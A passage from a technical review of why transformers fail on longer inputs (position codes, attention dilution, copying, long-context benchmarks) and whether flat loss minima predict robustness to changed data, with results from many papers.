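These scores do not depend on word order, so most transformers, including vision transformers, add position codes. Absolute codes add a vector for each position, either learned or calculated from sine waves. Rotary codes rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, which makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens. Other schemes add a number to the score based on that distance.

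A longer input can contain positions that were absent from training, and it spreads attention over more tokens. It may also require a procedure that the network learned only for short cases.

### Attention spread over more tokens

Suppose one of N tokens is relevant and its score is 8 higher than the others, which all have equal scores. Its attention weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + N − 1) (e⁸ is about 2,981). The weight is 0.75 when N is 1,000, 0.23 when N is 10,000 and 0.03 when N is 100,000. Each irrelevant token gets very little attention, but together they get most of it in the two longer inputs. For the weight to stay at 0.75, the gap in scores must grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the input becomes ten times longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the necessary gap also grows with log N when there are several relevant tokens.

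*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) measured this dilution in an experimental network with a softmax gate. The relevant tokens' share of the gate's extra capacity fell from 99.2% at 128 tokens to 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. Accuracy at those lengths was 98%, 84% and 3.5%. With its one constant set to match the share at 8,192 tokens, the simple formula gives 99.2% at 128 and 6.0% at 262,144, close to the measured shares.

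One repair multiplies all the scores by log N. A gap of g then becomes g log N, and the relevant token's term in the softmax becomes Nᵍ times as large as each of the others. If g is above 1, this ratio grows faster than the number of competing tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in collections of up to a million tokens to dilution. It studies length-aware changes to softmax and restricting attention to a shortlist of documents. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In one version, a gap of 1 lets a single relevant token receive all the attention at any length.

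### Positions never seen in training

The classic experiment on unseen positions is by Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*. They trained language models with 247 million weights on stretches of Wikipedia 512 tokens long, then tested them on longer stretches. The models differed only in their position codes. The table gives the perplexity, where lower is better:

| Test length | Sine waves | Rotary | T5 bias | ALiBi |
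|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 712 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 1,012 | 43.5 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| 2,512 | 132 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 |
| 12,512 | 373 | 69.7 | 64.9 | 18.3 |

With sine-wave position codes, the model could process about 50 tokens beyond its training length before it got worse. The limit rose to about 200 extra tokens with rotary codes and about 600 with the T5 bias, which learns a number for each range of distances between tokens. In a larger model with 1.3 billion weights, sine-wave codes began to fail at the first token beyond the training length.

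ALiBi, the method Press and colleagues introduced, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty per token is fixed and ranges from 1/2 to 1/256 across the eight attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel). The penalty also limits dilution. If all the scores are otherwise equal, the sum in the denominator of the softmax never exceeds about 257 times its largest term, even in the head with the smallest penalty. But in that head, the score of a token 10,000 places back is reduced by 39, so the token gets almost no weight. The steady perplexity therefore shows that long inputs no longer harm the model, but it is weak evidence that the model uses distant text. Press and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on longer inputs to the fact that cutting a text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens near the start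 of a piece, where the model has little preceding text to use.

Rotary codes failed more dramatically in LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested the 7-billion-weight version, which had trained on 2,048 tokens at a time. On books, its perplexity was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, so the loss per token rose from 2.0 to more than 6.9 although the weights were unchanged. The model also failed to use nearby text, and could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence was only 100 tokens earlier.

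Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that, with rotary codes, the attention score is a sum of 64 waves that depends on the distance between tokens. Training constrains this sum only at distances up to 2,048. When they fitted such a sum to random values between −1 and 1 within that range, it rose above 8,000 outside it.

Position interpolation lets a model handle longer inputs by squeezing the new positions into the range it was trained on. To extend a model from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, the researchers divided every position by 16, so position 32,000 became 2,000. The model then had to handle fractional positions, but these lay between positions it had been trained on. Rescaling without fine-tuning kept perplexity below 20 at 8,192 tokens. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning for the longest window, perplexity was 6.77 at 32,768 tokens. At 2,048 tokens it was 7.23, almost the same as before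 the extension. Without rescaling, more than 10,000 steps of fine-tuning extended the usable length only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

They also prove that the upper bound on the interpolation error is about 600 times smaller than the upper bound on scores outside the trained range. Both bounds are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how far apart the actual scores are. *YaRN* (2023) reports that the extra training takes a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude fewer than pre-training.

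Removing the position codes does not always solve the problem. According to *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024), models without codes still form internal representations of position. Beyond the training length, these representations differ from those formed in training, and attention collapses. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) gives short training sequences random position numbers from a larger range. This let networks trained on at most 40 tokens handle sequences of up to 500 on a test task.

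### Procedures that work only on short inputs

A model can have low perplexity without following any procedure exactly, so exact-answer tasks are a stricter test. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 107 million weights on ten such tasks, including addition, sorting and copying. For most tasks, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples up to 40. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to length 20, and the position codes differed mainly on longer examples. Networks with the T5 bias or no position code did best overall, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary and sine-wave codes did poorly. ALiBi may have ranked lower here because its distance penalty makes distant tokens harder to use, and addition can depend on a single distant digit.

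Copying shows why a learned procedure may fail on longer inputs. If a prompt contains a string of N tokens followed by a copy, each copied token's source lies about N places back. Learning to look 20 places back for 20-token strings does not teach a network to look 40 places back for 40-token strings. The network can instead search the original string for the last few tokens it wrote and copy the token that comes next, but this fails if the same sequence occurs more than once.

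Large models also make copying errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings made up of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer, with accuracy often falling well below 50%. At a fixed length of 1,000, accuracy also fell as the strings became more repetitive, as one would expect if the models partly rely on matching nearby text.

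Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. With enough varied data, the networks copied almost perfectly at those lengths but failed on longer strings under all four standard position schemes tested. Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer transformer with rotary position codes can copy exactly over a wide range of lengths, so deeper networks fail because of what they learn in training.

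The fix gives every token a row and a column number and starts a new row at each line break. When the original and the copy are on separate lines, each token and its copy have the same column number, whatever the sequence length. One-layer networks with this numbering copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length, and 12-layer networks at up to 100 times. The advantage largely disappeared when another symbol replaced the line break, although a version that learns where to start new rows still worked.

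In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) trained networks on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related task. The networks could then handle longer examples of the first task. This worked for arithmetic, string manipulation and maze navigation, and the transfer correlated with using the same attention heads for both tasks.

Theory partly predicts which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture by Zhou and others that a transformer can extend a task if it has a simple enough program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports a proof of a version of this conjecture for C-RASP, a variant based on counting. Under an idealised training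 procedure, transformers are guaranteed to extend exactly the tasks that C-RASP can define, such as deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros. Wen and colleagues report that copying strings with repeated parts is provably difficult for C-RASP, which agrees with their experiments.

The guarantee applies only once the training sequences are long enough. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on that length. Its proofs work by showing that short training inputs can reproduce the network's internal behaviour on long ones. More complex tasks need richer training data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) warns that the necessary sequences could be impractically long even if training always found the simplest solution that fits the data.

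### How released models do on long prompts

The newest models lose much less accuracy on long prompts than those of early 2026. In the MRCR v2 benchmark, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100.0% on prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91.5% to 73.8% between the same ranges. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 at 36.6% in the longer range. At a million tokens, it listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5%.

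The decline is larger when the model has to combine many pieces of the prompt. In GraphWalks, the prompt is filled with the connections of a network, and in one version the model must find all the points a certain number of steps from a given point. Agentpedia, a website that summarises model releases, reports Anthropic's scores for this version. Claude Mythos 5 dropped from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one. Longer prompts also contain larger networks, so these scores don't separate the effect of length from the effect of a bigger problem.

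More information can make a model's answers worse. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) asked models to identify the rule behind a series of interactions. Accuracy tended to fall in every model tested when the series grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, even though the models had more evidence. The difficulty of the questions also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used synthetic prompts of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well at first, but performance collapsed in all of them when the questions got harder.

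Users can often avoid long prompts. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on long tasks when software frequently condensed their earlier work. OpenAI says condensing can drop details, and its coding tool now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier text instead.

### Separating length from distracting content

Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable on longer inputs, even for simple tasks. Adding text to a prompt usually adds distractions too, so such results do not show whether length or content caused the decline.

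*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that longer inputs reduce performance by themselves. Across five models and tasks in mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In one test, the researchers hid the added tokens from attention but kept the gap in position numbers, and accuracy still fell. As a remedy, they propose asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

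*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that the masking test does not isolate length. Liu hid a sentence giving a secret code for a certain word in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then asked small open models for the code. With that sentence in the same place, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96 to 100% accurate when the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence. Masking the random numbers from attention, while keeping the position gap, lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens. Masking removes the competition for attention, so dilution cannot explain the drop. The more likely cause is the empty stretch of positions, which never occurs in ordinary training.

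When Liu filled the same space with other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21%. Liu attributes the drop to competition for attention, but many of these sentences gave a different code for the word in the question. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks one code as correct. A model that divided its probability evenly among k + 1 contradictory codes would have a loss of log(k + 1), which is about 3.9 at 32,000 tokens, where k averaged 50.5. The measured median loss was 4.76, so ambiguity could account for most of that loss.

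In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy was 97 to 100%, even though the other sentences had the same format as the evidence. Every longer text with this format contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment does not show how much same-format sentences matter at greater lengths when they don't contradict the evidence. Attention on the evidence predicted the loss much better than length did, explaining 35 to 58% of its variation compared with 2 to 8%. But Liu did not manipulate attention directly, and attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variation within texts free of contradictions.

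Length may matter more for reasoning than for retrieval. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Evidently, filler can lower accuracy even when it contains nothing to distract from the evidence.

### A minimum that narrows with length

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) connect input length to the geometry of the loss surface. They study tasks on strings of N bits and define a task's sensitivity as the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all strings. Parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones is even, has a sensitivity of N because flipping any bit alters the answer. The sensitivity of a majority vote grows only as √N, and that of reporting the first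 bit is 1.

They prove that a transformer computing a highly sensitive task must be fragile in weight space. Suppose its outputs are 1 and −1, and a small random step changes its weights. For long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

sensitivity / N

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity this is close to 1, however small the step. A network that always outputs zero would have the same squared error. For majority and first-bit tasks, the bound approaches zero as N grows, so the theorem does not predict fragility.

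This happens because attention averages over tokens. Changing one of N tokens typically changes an average by only about 1/N, so later steps have to magnify that difference to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, can do this, but it also magnifies small errors in the weights.

A model with one weight shows how a minimum can narrow as sequences get longer. Let the output be cos(πwk), where k is the number of ones. At w = 1, this gives the correct parity for every length. At w = 1.001, the output is still 99.8% of its correct value for 20 ones, but it is zero for 500 and has the wrong sign for 1,000. Training on short strings would hardly penalise this small error in the weight, even though it makes the answers wrong on long ones.

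Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each task and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, first-bit and averaging tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. When a network instead output the parity after each bit, so that every step depended only on the previous answer and one new bit, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

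This is good evidence that longer inputs can make minima sharper, but each network was trained and tested at a single length. Measuring the sharpness of one frozen network as its inputs grow would test more directly whether sharper minima cause networks to fail on longer inputs. The theorem also describes very long inputs and covers only encoders, where every token can attend to all the others. In most large language models, tokens can attend only to earlier ones.

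Wen and colleagues also say that their two-dimensional code improves the loss landscape for copying. Their theorem shows that, under a limit on the size of the weights, the global minima of a one-layer network trained on short strings also work on much longer ones. The theorem is about where the minima lie, not how sharp they are. The other studies of position codes and long prompts described here explain failures through the architecture, the training data or the content of the prompt. None of them measures the loss surface in weight space, so they do not show whether its shape contributes to large language models' failures on long prompts.

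## Comparisons across many models: does flatness predict which ones survive?

Developers can measure a trained network's sharpness before they know how its data will change. If networks at flat minima performed better after such changes, developers could use sharpness to choose between networks that score equally well on existing tests. Researchers have tested hundreds of networks for this relationship, with conflicting results.

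### The case for flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Part of the idea's appeal is that if the test surface is the training surface shifted sideways by a fixed distance, the loss at the trained weights rises in proportion to the curvature λ, so it rises less at a flat minimum.

However, flatness helps only with some kinds of change in the data, because by the shift formula a change can move a flat minimum much further than a sharp one. Suppose the new data adds a slope of 1 to two surfaces, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. The sharp minimum moves by 0.01 and the flat one by 1, so the loss at the old weights is 0.005 above the new minimum on the sharp surface and 0.5 above it on the flat one. In linear regression with noisy labels, the mean squared shift is proportional to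 1/λ, where λ is the curvature. The larger shift of a flat minimum then cancels the benefit of its lower curvature, and the average rise in loss is the same for every λ, provided the test surface has the same curvature.

Another argument is that flat minima are simpler. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber linked flatness to the length of a network's shortest description. If the loss may rise by 0.01, a weight with curvature 100 must be accurate to about 0.014, and one with curvature 1 only to about 0.14, so the second weight takes about 3.3 fewer bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that a short description requires the minimum to be about equally flat for every weight.

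Nitish Keskar and others provided experimental support in 2016. They found that networks trained with large batches of examples did worse on test data, and that this decline was correlated with sharper minima, according to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023).

### The same network at a sharper minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the main objection, which is that the same function can have very different sharpness. Take a network with a single rectified linear unit, whose output for input x is v·max(0, ux). With one training example (input 1, target 1) and positive u, the squared error is (uv − 1)². It is zero wherever uv = 1, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue there is

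2(u² + v²)

At u = v = 1, this is 4. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 raises it to about 200 but leaves the output unchanged for every input. Larger factors sharpen the minimum without limit. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same kind of rescaling works at every minimum of a rectified network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is nonzero.

Measuring the size of the low-loss region instead of its curvature does not solve the problem. In the example, the weights with uv between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip of infinite area along a hyperbola. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum of such a network has a low-loss region of infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

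Training may rarely reach the most lopsided copies of a network. In the example, infinitely small gradient steps keep u² − v² constant, so a run that starts with equal weights ends with equal weights. But two runs that start differently can still end with identical predictions and different sharpness.

A rescaled copy performs exactly as well on new data as the original because its outputs are the same. But adding noise of a fixed size to the weights, or fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, does more damage to whichever network is sharper. Sharpness can therefore matter for fine-tuning, as in overtrained language models, even if it does little to predict how well a network with frozen weights performs on new data.

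### Measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, a common reply to the objection, measures each change relative to the size of the weight being changed. If u changes by a fraction a and v by a fraction b, the loss in the example becomes about (a + b)² at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so both points are equally sharp by this measure.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that transformers allow many more weight changes that leave the outputs the same. For example, multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix and the key weights by a matching inverse leaves every attention score unchanged. If queries have 64 entries, the weights in each attention head can change this way in 64² = 4,096 independent directions. They define a "geodesic sharpness" that treats each set of equivalent weights as a single point and measures distance between these points along curved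 paths.

Relative flatness, another measure designed to ignore rescaling, combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights. Opazo found a flaw in a simplified version that researchers use because it takes less computation. Adding the same vector to the weights of every output class shifts all the class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between scores. The simplified measure, however, can grow without limit. Even the standard convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the measure on average, compared with weights centred on zero. Subtracting the average of the classes' weights before measuring fixes the flaw.

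A network's confidence also affects its sharpness. With cross-entropy loss, doubling all the outputs makes the network more certain without changing its answers. If doubling raises the probability q of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.988 in a linear two-class model, the factor q(1 − q) in the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.012. To remove this effect, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation.

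### Correlations across trained networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness with test error in several collections of networks. Within each comparison, all the networks had the same architecture and training set, so they lay on the same loss surface. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of 1 means that the sharper network always has the higher error, and −1 means that it always has the lower error.

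For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. The next collection was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned pictures. All but one had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best versions on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the sharper versions consistently did better on three changed test sets (artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs). For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation never exceeded 0.04 on either the original task or changed data.

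The researchers also trained 200 ResNet-18 classifiers and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of image alteration, sharper networks did clearly worse. But across all the ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. For the vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

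Geodesic sharpness gives stronger correlations, but their sign depends on the task. Da Silva and colleagues used the same 72 CLIP models, 35 BERT models and 50 small "diagonal" networks. They compared sharpness with the gap between training and test error, or with the test loss for the diagonal networks. The table gives the results for adaptive sharpness and for two versions of geodesic sharpness:

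| Networks | Adaptive | Geodesic, first version | Geodesic, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

A correlation of −0.71 means that in about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, the sharper model had the smaller gap. For BERT, the flatter model usually had the smaller gap. A developer would have to know the sign of the correlation in advance to choose a model this way, and da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the measure's use for prediction.

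The diagonal networks suggest one reason why the correlation changes sign. Such a network multiplies each input by a coefficient βᵢ, which is the product of two weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, on suitable data, the average adaptive sharpness over random directions is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, while the sharpness in the worst direction is proportional to the largest one. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a smaller sum than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), 1 instead of 2, but a larger maximum, 1 instead of 0.5, so which network counts as flatter depends on the measure. Which one predicts better depends on whether the target depends on one input or all four. Da Silva and colleagues used worst-direction measures in an experiment where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, which probably explains the negative correlations.

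Researchers continue to propose new measures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces one and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. The paper also cites a 2023 proof that flatness implies good generalisation in some cases, while in others even the flattest networks can fail to generalise.

### Why a correlation does not show a cause

The learning rate can make flatness correlate with either better or worse performance. Higher rates usually lead to flatter minima and often improve networks trained from scratch, so flatter networks tend to do better. When developers fine-tune CLIP, however, high rates disturb features it learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. The flatter versions then do worse on sketches and other changed data, although flatness itself may have no effect.

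Pooling networks from different kinds of training can also hide or reverse a trend, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found an example among 240 ResNet-18 classifiers. Flatness was strongly linked to a small gap between training and test accuracy in networks trained without regularisation, but there was no such link in those trained with both image alterations and sharpness-aware minimisation.

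Sharpness can vary even among networks that make no mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles, with 100 random seeds for each distance between the circles. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the circles moved closer together, because the boundary between the classes had to be more precise. When the researchers gave some points random labels instead, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy fell. High sharpness can therefore reflect either a fine distinction that the task requires or a memorised error. Local entropy is ambiguous in the same way, since it also depends on how mixed the classes are.

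A direct test of whether flatness makes a network robust would change its flatness and nothing else. Rescaling the layers does this for ordinary sharpness, since it leaves the predictions unchanged. No such test exists for a measure that gives the same value to all weight settings that compute the same function, because its value can change only if the function does.

Some researchers have tried to test for a cause by adding the simplified relative-flatness measure to the training loss. Opazo shows that this penalty depends on more than the network's function. In 45 paired tests, he trained two sets of weights that gave the same predictions for one step each. Their predictions diverged under the simplified penalty but not under the corrected version. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, interventions based on such measures substantially reduced generalisation, and the effect was reversible. These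 results show that the penalties influence what a network learns, but not that they act through flatness.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and others introduced, calculates two gradients in every training step. It calculates the first gradient, g, at the current weights and moves a short distance ρ uphill along it. It then calculates the second gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to step downhill. The loss at the higher point is about L + ρ‖g‖, where L is the loss at the original weights, so the method favours weights surrounded by gentle slopes.

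Mason-Williams and colleagues tested SAM on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They used ten random seeds and gave every method the same initial weights and data order for each seed. The table shows accuracy on the original test images and on corrupted copies with noise, poor contrast and other defects. In the last column, a higher number means a sharper minimum, despite the measure's name:

| Training method | Original images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Difference | Relative flatness |
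|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 13.5 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 13.1 | 75 |
| Image alterations | 88.6 | 68.8 | 19.8 | 2,903 |
| Image alterations and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 19.4 | 4,971 |

SAM raised accuracy by 7.7 points on corrupted images and by 7.4 points on the original images, so it hardly reduced the accuracy lost to corruption. Although SAM is designed to find flat minima, it led to sharper ones by all three measures in the study. Weight decay also made the minimum sharper, with almost no change in accuracy.

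Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharper minima can reflect more complex functions, which some tasks require. A difference in confidence could explain at least part of the pattern more simply. The ordinary network fitted nearly all its training images, and its confidence on test images differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the SAM network. Overconfidence flattens the cross-entropy surface, so the less confident SAM network would look sharper for that reason alone. Measuring sharpness again after normalising the outputs would test this explanation.

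SAM's benefit on changed data varies widely between studies. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that SAM beat Adam, a standard training method, by an average of 4.76% across four benchmarks, and that the strongest of the eight SAM variants beat Adam by 8.01%. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images only from 39.2% to 39.8%.

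Yang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 42.5%, by freezing the first few layers early in training. They had noticed that these layers' features were most stable under corruption at that stage. Freezing the layers early also made the loss surface on altered images flatter than freezing them late. But freezing also changes which features the network uses, so the experiment does not show that flatness caused the improvement.

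### Noise in the weights

Flatness should matter most when the weights themselves change. This happens in analogue computer chips, which save energy by storing weights as physical quantities but cannot store them exactly. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers and then added random noise to their weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. Besides ordinary training and SAM, they tried adding random noise during training. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 for different amounts of noise in use:

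| Training method | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 77.2 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.9 |
| Training noise 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Training noise 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

SAM worked best against small amounts of noise, while training with random noise worked best against large amounts. Increasing the size of SAM's uphill step did not help, and with ρ = 0.8, accuracy under the strongest noise fell to 19%. Jacobson and colleagues explain that large steps drive training into regions so flat that the gradient almost vanishes before the network has learned enough.

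Among the networks trained with random noise, those trained with more noise than they would meet in use did best. Jacobson and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They bound the test loss under noise by the training loss under stronger noise, plus a term that shrinks as the training noise grows. More training noise raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best amount can exceed the noise expected in use.

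How well a network tolerated noise on training data did not predict how well it tolerated noise on test data. On TinyImageNet, the networks trained with the strongest noise (0.08) had the highest training loss but also the highest test accuracy at every noise level compared.

This is strong evidence against using noisy training loss to choose a network, but weaker evidence against flatness. The noisy loss is the loss at the trained weights plus the average rise around them, and only the rise measures flatness. Strong training noise prevents a network from fitting its training data closely, so its noisy loss can be high even if the minimum is flat.

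### Equal scores on one test, different results on another

The BERT models came from a set of 100 that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 scored about the same on the original task, but on one part of HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

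Alexander D'Amour and others call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of many solutions training will find. The BERT models are different points in the low-loss region of one training loss surface. Their losses are similar on that surface and on the original test surface, but very different on the HANS surface.

The two-weight model has the same problem. Ordinary sharpness is the same at the weights (1, 1) and (−1, 3) because they have the same Hessian, yet they give opposite predictions at the input (1, 0). Adaptive sharpness, averaged over random directions, is about five times higher at (−1, 3) because the weights there are larger. Selecting for low adaptive sharpness would therefore pick (1, 1), which is right if the true answer at (1, 0) is 1 and wrong if it is −1, and the training data barely constrains that answer.

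A repeated test set is a milder check, because researchers collect new examples by the original procedure and the new test surface should differ only slightly from the old one. The best-known example is ImageNetV2, a second set of test photographs for ImageNet. Yang and colleagues used corrupted copies of both sets to test their early-freezing method on a smaller network, MobileNetV2, with 100 classes. On their error scale, freezing lowered the score from 95.8 to 92.8 on the original photographs and from 97.6 to 96.0 on the new ones, so the gain was about half as large on the new set. A related method, which resets the first layers to an earlier state partway through training, lowered the score by 2.4 on the original set and 2.0 on the new one.

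### Predicting failure from internal features

Instead of measuring the loss surface, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked at a network's internal features, the numbers that enter its final layer. The features of all the images in one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues measured each cloud's effective dimension D, its effective radius R and a quantity between 0 and 1 that they call utility, U. For k classes, these determine how many random combinations of the features are needed to separate the classes at least half of the time:

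kD / [U(1 + 1/R²)]

A smaller result means the classes are easier to separate. Halving both D and U leaves the result unchanged, so two networks can separate their original classes equally well with very different features. This may be why accuracy on the original task can fail to reflect the difference.

Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures, including ResNet and VGG, with different learning rates and other settings. They tested how useful the networks' features were for classifying images from new classes. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the original data could differ markedly on the new classes. Low dimension and low utility predicted poor results much better than the original accuracy did. The researchers interpret this as overspecialisation, in which a network discards information that its original task does not need.

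They then tested the measures on 20 published ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on ImageNet, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they did better on new datasets. This is useful to developers, who commonly choose between such weights by ImageNet accuracy.

The study does not directly compare these measures with sharpness. It also tests a different kind of survival, because classifying new classes requires training a new final layer, whereas the tests on sketches and corrupted images kept the whole network frozen. The published weights came from different training procedures, so an unmeasured difference between those procedures could explain the correlation here too. A fair comparison would measure sharpness, dimension and utility in the same networks and test those networks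 on the same changed data.
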